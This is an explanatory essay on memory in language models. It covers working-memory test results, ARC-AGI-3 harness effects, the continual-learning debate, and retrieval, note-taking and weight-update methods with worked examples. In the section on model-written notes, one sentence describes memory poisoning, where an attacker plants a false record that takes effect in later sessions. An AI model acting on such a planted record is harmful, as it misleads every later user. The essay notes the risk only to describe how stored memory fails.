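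| Test | Accuracy of the six models | Approximate human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Reversing 15 digits | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Card sorting, with the human instructions | 12–32% | 77% |
| Middle letter, with conflicting neighbours | about 40–60% | 93–96% |

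The models' advantage is greatest on tasks that only require copying. It shrinks or disappears when they have to reverse a list or keep changing which letter they compare. Larger models had larger spans, with a correlation of 0.82 between parameter count and average span score. This supports the case for scaling, though a correlation across six models is weak evidence.

The models did worst on the last two tests, which measure flexibility and attentional control. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player sorts cards by number, shape or colour and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards. Most of the models scored about 31%, close to the score expected from choosing one of the three rules at random. They rarely made the common human mistake of sticking with the old rule after a change, because they had not learned that rule.

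The researchers then explicitly told the models to keep the rule after a correct answer and change it after a wrong one, but the best score rose only to 52%. The exact scores depend on the set-up. An earlier version of the study, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), reported 27% to 44% for the same task.

In the test of attentional control, the model sees a row of letters and must respond to the middle one. X and C require one response, and B and V the other. In "B B C B B", the outer letters match the wrong response, and the models did little better than chance. According to the earlier version of the study, they may have had trouble with the idea of a centre rather than with distraction.

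Written reasoning largely fixed the models' failures on this test. It raised one Llama model's accuracy in conflicting cases from 47% to 91%, and a larger Qwen model's from 64% to 98.5%. But the models often wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens to answer a question that a person answers in less than half a second. Reasoning did not reliably improve their memory spans, and it helped much less with card sorting, where the best result was 53% and many attempts were still unfinished after 30,000 tokens. One model received feedback that its rule was correct and then wrote that the rule might have changed.

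These results suggest that chat models don't lack capacity. People with larger spans tend to be better at card sorting, but De Langis and colleagues found no such relationship in the models. The models could hold all the feedback they needed but failed to use the latest piece of it, so a larger window would not have helped.

It is unclear how far this applies to current systems. The six models date from 2024, and the reasoning models in the study were also small. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable and have done well on a harder test of learning rules from feedback.

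### Why accuracy can fall as the window fills

More text can even make a model perform worse. A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, which scores every earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token's weight is proportional to *e* raised to its score.

Suppose that one token contains the needed fact and scores 8 points higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Among 1,000 tokens, it gets *e*^8/(*e*^8 + 999), or 75% of the weight. Among 100,000 tokens, it gets only 3%. Real models do much better than this toy example because they run many of these calculations in parallel and can learn to separate the scores more sharply. But a margin that is large enough in a short text may be too small in a long one. Text that resembles the needed fact is a particular problem because it also scores high, so the outdated 40 in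 the guest list takes more weight from the needed fact than a remark about the weather does.

The position of information in the prompt also affects how well a model uses it. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave models a question along with 10 to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came near the beginning or the end. With 20 or 30 documents and the answer in the middle, GPT-3.5 could do worse than with no documents.

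In the 2025 version of the card-sorting test, every model became less accurate as the conversation grew longer. Only the latest feedback mattered, so the older turns could distract the model but not help it.

By 2026, the best models had become very good at finding things in long texts. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, but 73.8% on texts of 512,000 to a million. Astra scored 100% on the shorter texts and 96.3% on the longer ones.

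Working through a long text is still harder for models than finding a passage in it. The GraphWalks test fills the context window with a list of links between points and asks the model to follow them. According to ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも* (October 2026), Google tested three models on texts of 256,000 to a million tokens and measured 84.2% for its own Gemini 4 Argon, 71.8% for Astra and 66.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* gives much higher scores for the same models, from 90.6% to 99.7%, presumably for shorter texts. All these figures come from companies testing their own products against competitors or predecessors, but they suggest that a model may be able to find any passage in a million tokens and still make mistakes when it has to combine many of them.

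### Two ways of running ARC-AGI-3

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest recent evidence of how much the handling of text matters. It consists of turn-based grid games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things out. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 environments, but every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

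The score rewards efficient play. For each level, it divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, squares the result and caps it at 1. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for that level. A score of 62.7% therefore does not mean the model solved 62.7% of the games. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

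OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped with difficult mathematics, did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

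OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and replaced old text with summaries. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much as before.

In September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's methods to preserve private reasoning and summarise long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation, gives results for each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

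| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

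The model and the games were the same with both harnesses, so the gap must come from what the harness preserves. Reasoning effort made a big difference when the harness discarded the reasoning, but almost none when the harness kept it. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did far better with no reasoning effort in the adapter, which keeps the reasoning, than with maximum effort in the standard harness. On the games that Astra solved under both conditions, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

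In the standard harness, a model keeps little more than a few notes from each turn. Astra's notes were very good. One short line recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. But Astra still did much worse than when it kept its full reasoning, which is strong evidence that some apparent failures of reasoning are really failures to preserve earlier work.

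A harness does not necessarily make up for a weak model. In the standard harness, without OpenAI's memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and the newer Astra scored 62.7%. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with those settings to Sol's 7.8% without them, which wrongly credits the whole difference to the model. Sol's 38.3% with similar settings is a closer comparison, but it comes from a different set of games.

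The test also changed two settings together, so it cannot tell us whether preserving the reasoning or summarising old text mattered more.

Whether 99.9% is a fair score depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed in the standard harness, which is also the same for every company's model. OpenAI replies that it trains its models with their reasoning preserved and sells them that way. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects software designed for the benchmark. He has good reason to distinguish them, because one harness built by hand for a known game gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 97.1%, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game.

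The adapter result is more relevant to usefulness, because customers can use the same settings. The games are still much tidier than most work. ARC Prize notes that their rules are fixed and their goals closed-ended, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Practice on similar puzzles may also have helped. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July but improved much less on a private set of puzzle games. Astra also appeared after the format became public, so practice may have contributed to its high scores too. Practice cannot explain the gap between the harnesses, since any such practice would have been the same in both.

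## Episodic memory and the case that its absence limits usefulness

Working memory serves the current task, while episodic memory is a lasting record of particular past events that a person can recall when they become relevant. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term "episodic memory" in 1972 to distinguish remembering events from knowing facts, which he called semantic memory. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but don't remember when they learned it, so this knowledge is semantic. Someone who remembers getting lost in Paris one evening is using episodic memory.

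Psychologists also describe procedural memory, which holds skills such as riding a bicycle, and prospective memory, which holds things a person still has to do. Training gives a chat model an enormous semantic memory and abilities that resemble procedural memory, such as writing a sonnet or a sorting program, but its weights contain nothing about yesterday's conversation.

### The cable repair

*Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component* uses Newman's example of planning for a cable technician's visit, which takes all four kinds of memory. The cable box has died, so the planner has to get through an evening without television or internet and make sure somebody is home for the technician the next afternoon.

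| Step in the plan | What the planner draws on | Kind of memory |
|---|---|---|
| He would rather not stay home himself | He has a planning session tomorrow afternoon | Prospective |
| His wife, Alice, can't stay home either | Her calendar shows a client meeting | External (a record outside the head) |
| Bob can cover for him at the session | Who will attend, and who would do it well | Semantic |
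| He must tell Bob | A note on his to-do list | External |
| The technician may have nowhere to park | The last one who came in mid-afternoon had trouble | Episodic |
| Alice should take the car to work | They have a reserved space, and their car would be in it | Semantic or episodic |
| They will miss a show | A new episode comes out tonight | Prospective |
| They can watch it through a laptop and a phone | How to connect the devices | Procedural |

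When Newman wrote, ChatGPT had no access to this household's information. An assistant connected to the couple's calendars and email could now supply several of the rows, but the parking problem is much harder.

### Recalling a fact nobody asked for

The task doesn't mention parking. To think of it, the planner has to think of the technician's van, then the space it needs, and then recall the relevant part of a bad afternoon some time ago. This is one reason Newman distrusted searches for similar text, which might just as easily return an irrelevant detail, such as the last technician's name, Chip.

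A model can fail in this way even when it already has the fact. Newman describes a Microsoft researcher who gave a language model an online shop's monthly sales, which were flat from October to February except for a rise in December. The researcher mentioned the shop had run an advertisement in early December and asked whether it had caused the rise. The model said it probably had. Its training data must have mentioned many times that people shop before Christmas, but the model didn't use that knowledge.

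Reasoning in writing may help with both examples. A model that lists every possible cause of a December rise will probably include Christmas, and one that lists everything a visiting technician needs may include a parking space. It can then search its records for "parking". An ordinary search then replaces unprompted recall, but the model must also check dozens of needs that turn out not to be a problem, which people usually don't have to consider. Newman estimates that long-term memory may have to pick a few facts from a few million, while a chat model's attention picks from a few thousand.

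It also helps to keep a record of events, not only a list of useful facts, because a detail that seems trivial may matter later. When the last technician left, his difficulty with parking hardly seemed worth writing down. If software had reduced the visit to "cable repaired on Tuesday", no later search could have found the parking problem.

### The employee who is always new

The argument that missing memory limits usefulness runs as follows:

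1. Most valuable work depends on knowledge of a particular firm, project or person.
2. People acquire this local knowledge by doing the job.
3. A model with fixed weights and no lasting record of its work cannot acquire it by doing the job.
4. The model therefore starts every day as a new hire, however able it is, and somebody has to instruct and correct it like one.

Patel (2025) made a version of this argument in a widely read essay that June, based on work for his podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build tools in which language models tidied automatic transcripts, picked clips to post and helped him write essays. These are short, text-in, text-out tasks that should suit a language model well, but he rated the results five out of ten. He was more bothered that he couldn't improve them. A human editor notices small things and improves over time, but with a model he could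 only keep rewriting the instructions.

The models did improve within a session. When an essay was going badly, Patel would rewrite a paragraph himself and show it to the model, and its suggestions for the next paragraph could then be good. But the model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Summaries did not reliably solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid an improvement that Patel had worked hard to find with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

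Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student a single attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student, who has never played either. He thinks no set of notes would be good enough. He therefore concluded that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had predicted on the podcast that companies would automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 a model would learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar role.

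Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that AI companies were paying a whole industry to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, he argued, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. But a company might train for Excel now to earn money while it waits for something better. Patel grants that it makes sense to teach common tools once, in training, but argues that most of what a job requires isn't common.

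He illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her recent work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that they could easily train a model for that. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point. The lab prepares slides in its own way, the next small task will be just as specific to the lab, and building a training pipeline for each one would take too much work. A person would learn each task from a few words of feedback.

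### How much work needs local knowledge?

In his reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the June essay but doubted that an inability to learn on the job was what usually held models back. Software agents of the time could not match a human who had three hours for the task, usually because they were bad at acting in steps or were just confused. Three hours leaves little time to learn a job, so missing experience explains little of that failure. But he wrote in mid-2025, and agents have since become far less confused. The better they get at a single session's work, the more of the remaining failures could be due to a lack of memory.

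Patel narrowed the premise a year later. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, he concedes that many tasks of a software engineer, analyst or accountant are common ones, for which companies can train a model in advance. He estimates that models learn from roughly a million times as much text as a person takes in before adulthood. But a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, and he takes AI companies' revenue as a sign that such training is enormously valuable. He still thinks that some jobs, including software engineering, bring daily problems far from anything in the training data, and he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

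Local knowledge therefore matters much more for replacing an employee than for taking over one of their tasks. The support agent that closes 70 tickets out of 100 needs the customer's file and the company's refund policy, both of which are written down. An AI replacing the head of support would need to know things that aren't written down, such as which policies nobody follows. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026, quotes Mowshowitz as saying that language models could have a transformational impact even if they never got continual learning and stayed at roughly their current level. That is compatible with Patel's claim about whole jobs.

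### What a model can learn by reading

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, answered Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He considers today's models AGI already and argues that continual learning, as Patel describes it, doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress. According to Transformer, he expects developers who keep scaling whole systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". On this view, a model doesn't need to change if the software around it supplies the right context.

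A reader's comment on the Interconnects essay suggests that Patel and Lambert are partly discussing different things, since Patel means changes to the weights and Lambert's "memory" is closer to information in the prompt. *Prosaic Continual Learning* also argues that context and stored memories can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes, though it presents its training method as an untested sketch.

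Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best example for this side on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context window and start work. He said customers seldom complain about Claude's lack of familiarity with their code. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one.

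Amodei's evidence is an impression from inside a company that sells the product. Patel reminded him of a study from the previous year in which experienced developers believed AI had made them more productive, when it had made them about 20% less productive. Snorkel AI, a data company, describes coding agents that explore the same code from scratch in every new session, while a person stops exploring after one or two tasks. This repeated reading adds to *c*, the cost of running the model in the supervision cost formula, but takes none of the employee's time. She does have to explain anything that nobody has written down, which adds to *i*, the hours she spends giving instructions.

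Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over six months of full-time work, or roughly 1,000 hours, that comes to 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens, which is only a few times the size of the largest context windows in common use. But the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) puts a single hour of video at around a million tokens. A recording of everything on a video editor's screen over the same six months would come to about a billion tokens.

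The same essay reports that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its context. At that rate, the words would need about 860 gigabytes and the video about 320 terabytes. Newer designs can compress this, and nobody would want to keep every frame, but the gap between the two figures explains much of the disagreement. Amodei's case is strong for jobs that people learn through words, but much weaker for those they learn by watching.

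Patel's saxophone analogy suggests that some skills can't be conveyed in text of any length. But playing an instrument is a physical skill, and much of what an employee learns in an office is closer to facts and preferences, which people do pass on through handover notes and style guides. His own essay-writing sessions also count against the analogy, because the model learned enough of his style from one rewritten paragraph to improve the next, with no change to its weights. The software then discarded that example, which is a good argument for keeping a lasting record but a weaker one for updating the weights.

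*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* holds that no amount of context will make up for a model's inability to learn continually. In a comment on that post, its author argues that evidence can only help a learner choose among ideas it can already consider, and that the right idea may be far from any of them. This is a serious worry about a model that has to found a new science, but less of a worry about one that has to learn that a client dislikes phone calls before ten.

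### Forgetting, and learning in the weights

ChatGPT now keeps notes between conversations, which are a lasting record of a kind, but Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* confirmed in 2026 that chat models' weights still do not change in use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but forms no new ones. The publication Transformer compares it to the condition of the hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he cannot remember finding them.

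Forgetting is one obstacle to updating a model's weights, and it was among Skalse's objections to relying on scale. But people forget too. Transformer's writer passed calculus twelve years ago and expects she would fail it today. Employees forget most of what happens at work and are still valuable, so a model doesn't need perfect recall to be useful.

But this answer is only partly convincing, because people forget gradually, whereas new training can abruptly overwrite what a neural network knew, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. An employer could tolerate a model that slowly lost track of old projects. It would be a more serious problem if the model forgot the tax code when it learned the new expenses policy.

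Several people at Anthropic have suggested that the problem will soon be solved. Transformer reports that in August 2025 Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He also guessed that there was about an even chance that, within one to three years, a model would match a human editor with six months' experience.

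Neither of Amodei's periods has ended. Douglas's prediction looks too early, since in August 2026 Patel was still describing continual learning as a future development. In October, Google Research described a method for moving what a model learns in use into its weights during a scheduled "sleep", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*.

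Greenblatt suspects that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. That would suggest the gap between people and models is one of degree. Models are worse at judging their own results and need many more examples, but they are improving at both. If he is right, memory and error detection are less separate than they seem, because a model that mistakes bad work for good will learn the wrong lesson from it. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably fix models' performance on Patel's podcast tasks, but no company had made this easy for customers.

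Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to Patel that there was an even chance of AI learning flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. He expects AI systems to take over AI research first and then solve the problem quickly. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover how learning works, when human researchers have been trying for most of a century. His objection has some force, but it assumes that a system must have an ability before it can discover how to produce it, and people design aircraft without being able to fly themselves.

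What a model learns in its weights may also be lost when the model is replaced. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz asks what would happen to everything a model had learned on the job when a new model replaces it every two months. A firm can give its notes and files to the next model, but it may not be able to transfer the changes in the old model's weights.

### How Patel's position had changed by late 2026

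Models have been getting better at Patel's own tasks. In February 2026 he told Amodei that they might do a seven-out-of-ten job of finding clips in a transcript. Eight months earlier he had given them a five for his text tasks in general. Both scores were offhand. However, he reported no improvement in the models' ability to learn from him. He still hired people and still complained that he couldn't coach a model as he would an employee.

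In June 2026 he laid out the case against his own view. If models learn well enough within a session, and a session can last six months, they may never need to change their weights. He answered that a growing context takes too much memory, and that people learn by compressing experience into intuitions rather than keeping all of it at hand. Any lesson that stays in one session is also lost to every other user. But he did move one milestone earlier, suggesting that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up or thumbs down, and, if the week went well, put its lessons into the model's weights.

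The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published that August, repeats the saxophone analogy and the central claim. Patel still does not believe that models which only write notes from session to session can do whole jobs as competently as people. The claim is now clearly about whole jobs, and his June concessions about common tasks still stand.

Another sign of change appears on the page for a September episode, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. A sponsor's message in Patel's voice says his team uses an AI agent called Grok Bot as a producer. When his editor posts a rough cut of an interview, the agent opens the transcript and matches Patel's notes to the moments they refer to. This is paid advertising, so it is poor evidence of the agent's quality. The task is also only part of the editor's job, and a human editor still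 makes the cut.

### Is memory now the main constraint?

The founders of Engram, a start-up that wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, make a stronger claim than Patel does. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they say that memory and continual learning, not raw intelligence, are the real bottleneck in AI. They would have a business reason to say this even if it were false.

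Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) makes the more modest claim that people increasingly see continual learning as one of the areas where humans are furthest ahead of AI. But the size of a gap doesn't show how much it matters. Humans are even further ahead in their sense of smell, but that gap matters little for most office work.

Memory is the main constraint if improving it alone would add more useful work than improving anything else alone. A firm could test this by giving 50 related jobs, such as monthly reports for the same client, to an older model and a newer one. Each model would do the whole series twice, once with a record of its earlier jobs and once without. If memory is the main constraint, the older model with a record should overtake the newer model without one, and its lead should grow as the jobs go on. If the newer model without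 a record is still ahead on the fiftieth job, the claim is false for that kind of work.

The firm could also test a model that keeps no record but is given a two-page briefing written by an employee. If the briefing works as well as the record of 49 jobs, the model needed better instructions rather than a memory. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, describes something like this from his own use. Once the technology is ready and he has figured out how to make AI do something, he considers the matter settled. In such cases the user has done the learning and needs to do it only once.

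The limited evidence points in both directions. Patel's scores rose as models improved, without any learning on the job. When he asked Amodei about video editors, Amodei said that unreliable computer use was one obstacle to deployment. On OSWorld, a test of that skill, Anthropic's models had gone from perhaps 15% to between 65% and 70% in a little over a year. Patel replied that even a model that used a computer perfectly would be no use to him if it couldn't learn his taste. They may both be right. If a job requires both abilities, neither is enough on its own, and it makes little sense to call either *the* constraint.

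Patel doesn't expect memory to be the last obstacle either. In December 2025 he predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but that he would still be explaining which abilities were missing.

Customers' behaviour may eventually test the value of memory better than any benchmark. In August 2026 Patel observed that he can start a program with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. A company that replaced an experienced engineer halfway through a project would lose months of accumulated knowledge. The ease of switching models suggests that they had accumulated very little that users would miss, and that people found them worth paying for anyway. If firms begin to turn down a clearly better model because the old one has learned how they work, that will show they value memory more than the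 gain in ability.

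## Ways to give a model lasting memory, and how well they work

Suppose an employee asks a chat model on Monday to draft a cost estimate for a client called Hartley. The model gives the prices in dollars, and she replies, "Hartley wants everything in euros." On Tuesday she tells the model that Hartley has leased a warehouse in Lyon. On Friday she opens a new conversation and types, "Draft the cost estimate for the Lyon warehouse." The estimate should be in euros, although all her other clients pay in dollars.

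Memory saves her time only if the model applies the correction without a reminder.

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory inside a model, such as its weights, from memory in an external store. Developers can keep a correction from Monday available to a model on Friday by keeping the whole week's text in the context window, searching stored records, letting the model write notes, or changing its weights.

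### Keeping everything in the context

The simplest method is to save every message and place the whole record in front of Friday's request. This way, nobody has to decide on Monday which messages will matter on Friday. The model has the correction, the remark about the warehouse and the new request in one text, and only has to connect them.

The drawback is that the model must process the whole record, which grows every day. Epoch AI estimates the size of a record of someone's work by assuming the person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute. The thinking adds 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Rounded up to 100,000 tokens a day, the total is about 35 million a year. That is several times Patel's figure for what an employee hears and reads, mostly because it includes unspoken thought.

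Recording the employee's screen takes far more space. Epoch AI assumes 250 tokens per screenshot and two screenshots a second, or 500 tokens a second.

| Context window | Screen recording it can hold |
|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | about half an hour |
| 10 million tokens | about 6 hours |
| 10 billion tokens | about 8 months |

The eight-month figure is based on recording day and night. Ten billion tokens last about 5,600 hours, which is more than two and a half years of 40-hour weeks, so a window of that size would hold more of an employee's experience than the table suggests. A million tokens would last about half an hour.

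Epoch AI found that context windows had been growing thirtyfold a year. At that rate, a million-token window would reach 10 billion tokens in under three years. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI's example, already had a million-token window, and OpenAI's published long-text tests from September 2026 still stopped at a million. Cost is one obstacle to longer windows. Google DeepMind had a version of the older Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take 10 million tokens, but did not release it because it was too expensive to run.

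Typically, the model has the correction in its text but doesn't act on it. Accuracy often falls as the context window fills, and in this example the record contains dozens of estimates in dollars and a single line about euros. The record also includes Monday's mistake. Epoch AI notes that models can give too much weight to their earlier errors in a long conversation, so users often prefer to start again. In Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a vending-machine business, some models lost large sums well before their windows were full.

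### Searching stored records

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, keeps the records outside the model and copies only a few of them into the context. It works in four steps:

1. Software cuts the week's conversations into short passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. On Friday, the software turns the new request into a vector **q** and compares it with each passage's vector **p**, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, **q**·**p**/(|**q**||**p**|). A value near 1 means the two point in almost the same direction.
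4. It pastes the best matches, often the top ten, in front of the request.

Retrieval uses far fewer tokens than giving the model the whole conversation. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) compared the methods on LoCoMo, a set of ten long artificial conversations with questions about them. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, including the whole conversation took about 23,000 tokens per question, while retrieval took about 650.

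Retrieval fails when the record that matters doesn't resemble the request. Friday's message mentions neither Hartley nor a currency. The closest matches are probably Tuesday's remark about the warehouse and many other cost estimates, so "Hartley wants everything in euros" may rank fifteenth and not be retrieved. A second search for "Hartley" would find it, but basic retrieval searches only once.

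### Notes the model writes itself

A model can also select what to keep by writing notes. After Monday's correction, it writes a note such as "Hartley: prices in euros", and on Tuesday it adds "Lyon warehouse: leased by Hartley". Software saves the notes and inserts them at the start of each new conversation. On Friday the model has both notes in its input and can combine them without a search. The notes may take only a few hundred tokens, though writing and revising them also takes computation.

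A badly worded note can do more harm than no note. For example, an employee might correct the model because one client wants estimates in euros. If the model writes "User prefers euros", every client gets an estimate in euros. If it writes "Currency: euros" and the employee later says that another client wants dollars, it may replace the note and lose the first correction.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found mistakes like this when it tested ChatGPT's memory in August 2024. For each of 97 questions, people typed in a short history of three to six conversations, then asked the question in a new one. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it could read the full history. ChatGPT running on GPT-4o, with only its saved notes, answered 58% correctly, and it tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on. It reached 71% with the smaller GPT-4o mini, so the stronger model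 was not better at keeping notes. Coze, another commercial assistant, scored 33% with GPT-4o and often failed to record facts that users mentioned only in passing.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes further ways in which stored records go wrong. A summary written months ago can override newer evidence because it matches the search better. Condensing records can remove the exact date or reference number that a later action needs. The contents of a deleted record can survive in a summary. An attacker can also plant a false record in an ordinary conversation, and it may take effect much later. Unlike a wrong answer, which usually affects only one conversation, a wrong record can affect every later one.

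Commercial products mostly combine notes with search, as ChatGPT does with its saved memories and past chats. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Claude also condenses conversations into a profile that the software inserts into later ones. Programmers can give Claude a file named CLAUDE.md, which works like an onboarding document and loads again in each session. The newsletter Universe of AI reported in 2026 that Anthropic had opened a public test of memory for Claude Managed Agents, so that agents can carry what they learn from one session into the next. It also reported that OpenAI's Codex had gained a memory feature called Chronicle.

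### Changing the weights

The remaining method is to teach the correction to the model itself. Software turns Monday's exchange into training examples, such as a request for a Hartley estimate paired with an answer in euros. It then measures the model's error *L* on those examples and moves the weights *w* a small step in the direction that reduces it:

*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*

Here ∇*L* is the gradient, which gives how the error changes with each weight, and *η* sets the size of the step. After enough steps, the software saves the new weights and uses them on Friday. The correction no longer takes up any context, and nobody has to search for it.

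Training separate weights for each user takes computation, but running them can be the bigger problem. A company normally saves money by processing many users' requests together with the same weights, which is much harder if each user has different ones. One remedy is to leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on. The best-known kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a large matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin matrices of width 8 contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the large matrix's 16.8 million. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that businesses will be a promising market, because a whole firm could share one set of weights trained on its code, documents and messages.

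### Why new training erases old learning

The typical failure is catastrophic forgetting, and a model with only two weights is enough to show how it happens.

Suppose a model computes *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and writes cost estimates in euros if *y* is positive and in dollars if *y* is negative. The input *x*₁ is 1 for every estimate, and *x*₂ is 1 only if the client is Hartley. At first *w*₁ = −1 and *w*₂ = 0, so every client gets estimates in dollars.

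If we now train the model on Monday's correction alone, the target is *y* = 2 for a Hartley estimate. Both inputs are 1, so gradient descent changes both weights equally, stopping at *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 1.5. Hartley's output is then 2, as intended. But for any other client, *x*₂ is 0 and the output is 0.5, so the model now writes all its estimates in euros.

The model could have fit both lessons with *w*₁ = −1 and *w*₂ = 3, which give Hartley euros and everyone else dollars. Training missed this solution because no example showed other clients still getting dollars. Gradient descent can find it if the developer mixes old examples with the new one, which is called replay. A large model has far more weights than it needs for one correction, but its tasks share those weights, and nobody can replay everything the model has learned.

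Researchers at Google have tried changing the network's design instead. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two of their proposals. Titans, from the end of 2024, adds a small memory network that changes its own weights while the model is in use. The memory network makes larger changes for surprising inputs and lets old associations fade, while the rest of the model stays fixed. After further training for the task, Titans answered over 90% of questions correctly on a test that scattered facts across a million tokens. Its largest version had only 760 million parameters.

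Hope, a later design by the same group, divides parts of the network into blocks that change at different speeds. The fast blocks pick up new information, while the slow ones preserve older learning. In one experiment, models had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. A standard model that learned them only from its context lost much of its Manchu when it began Kalamang. A version of Hope with three levels of memory did almost as well as when it learned a single language. The researchers built this version from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on a further 15 billion tokens.

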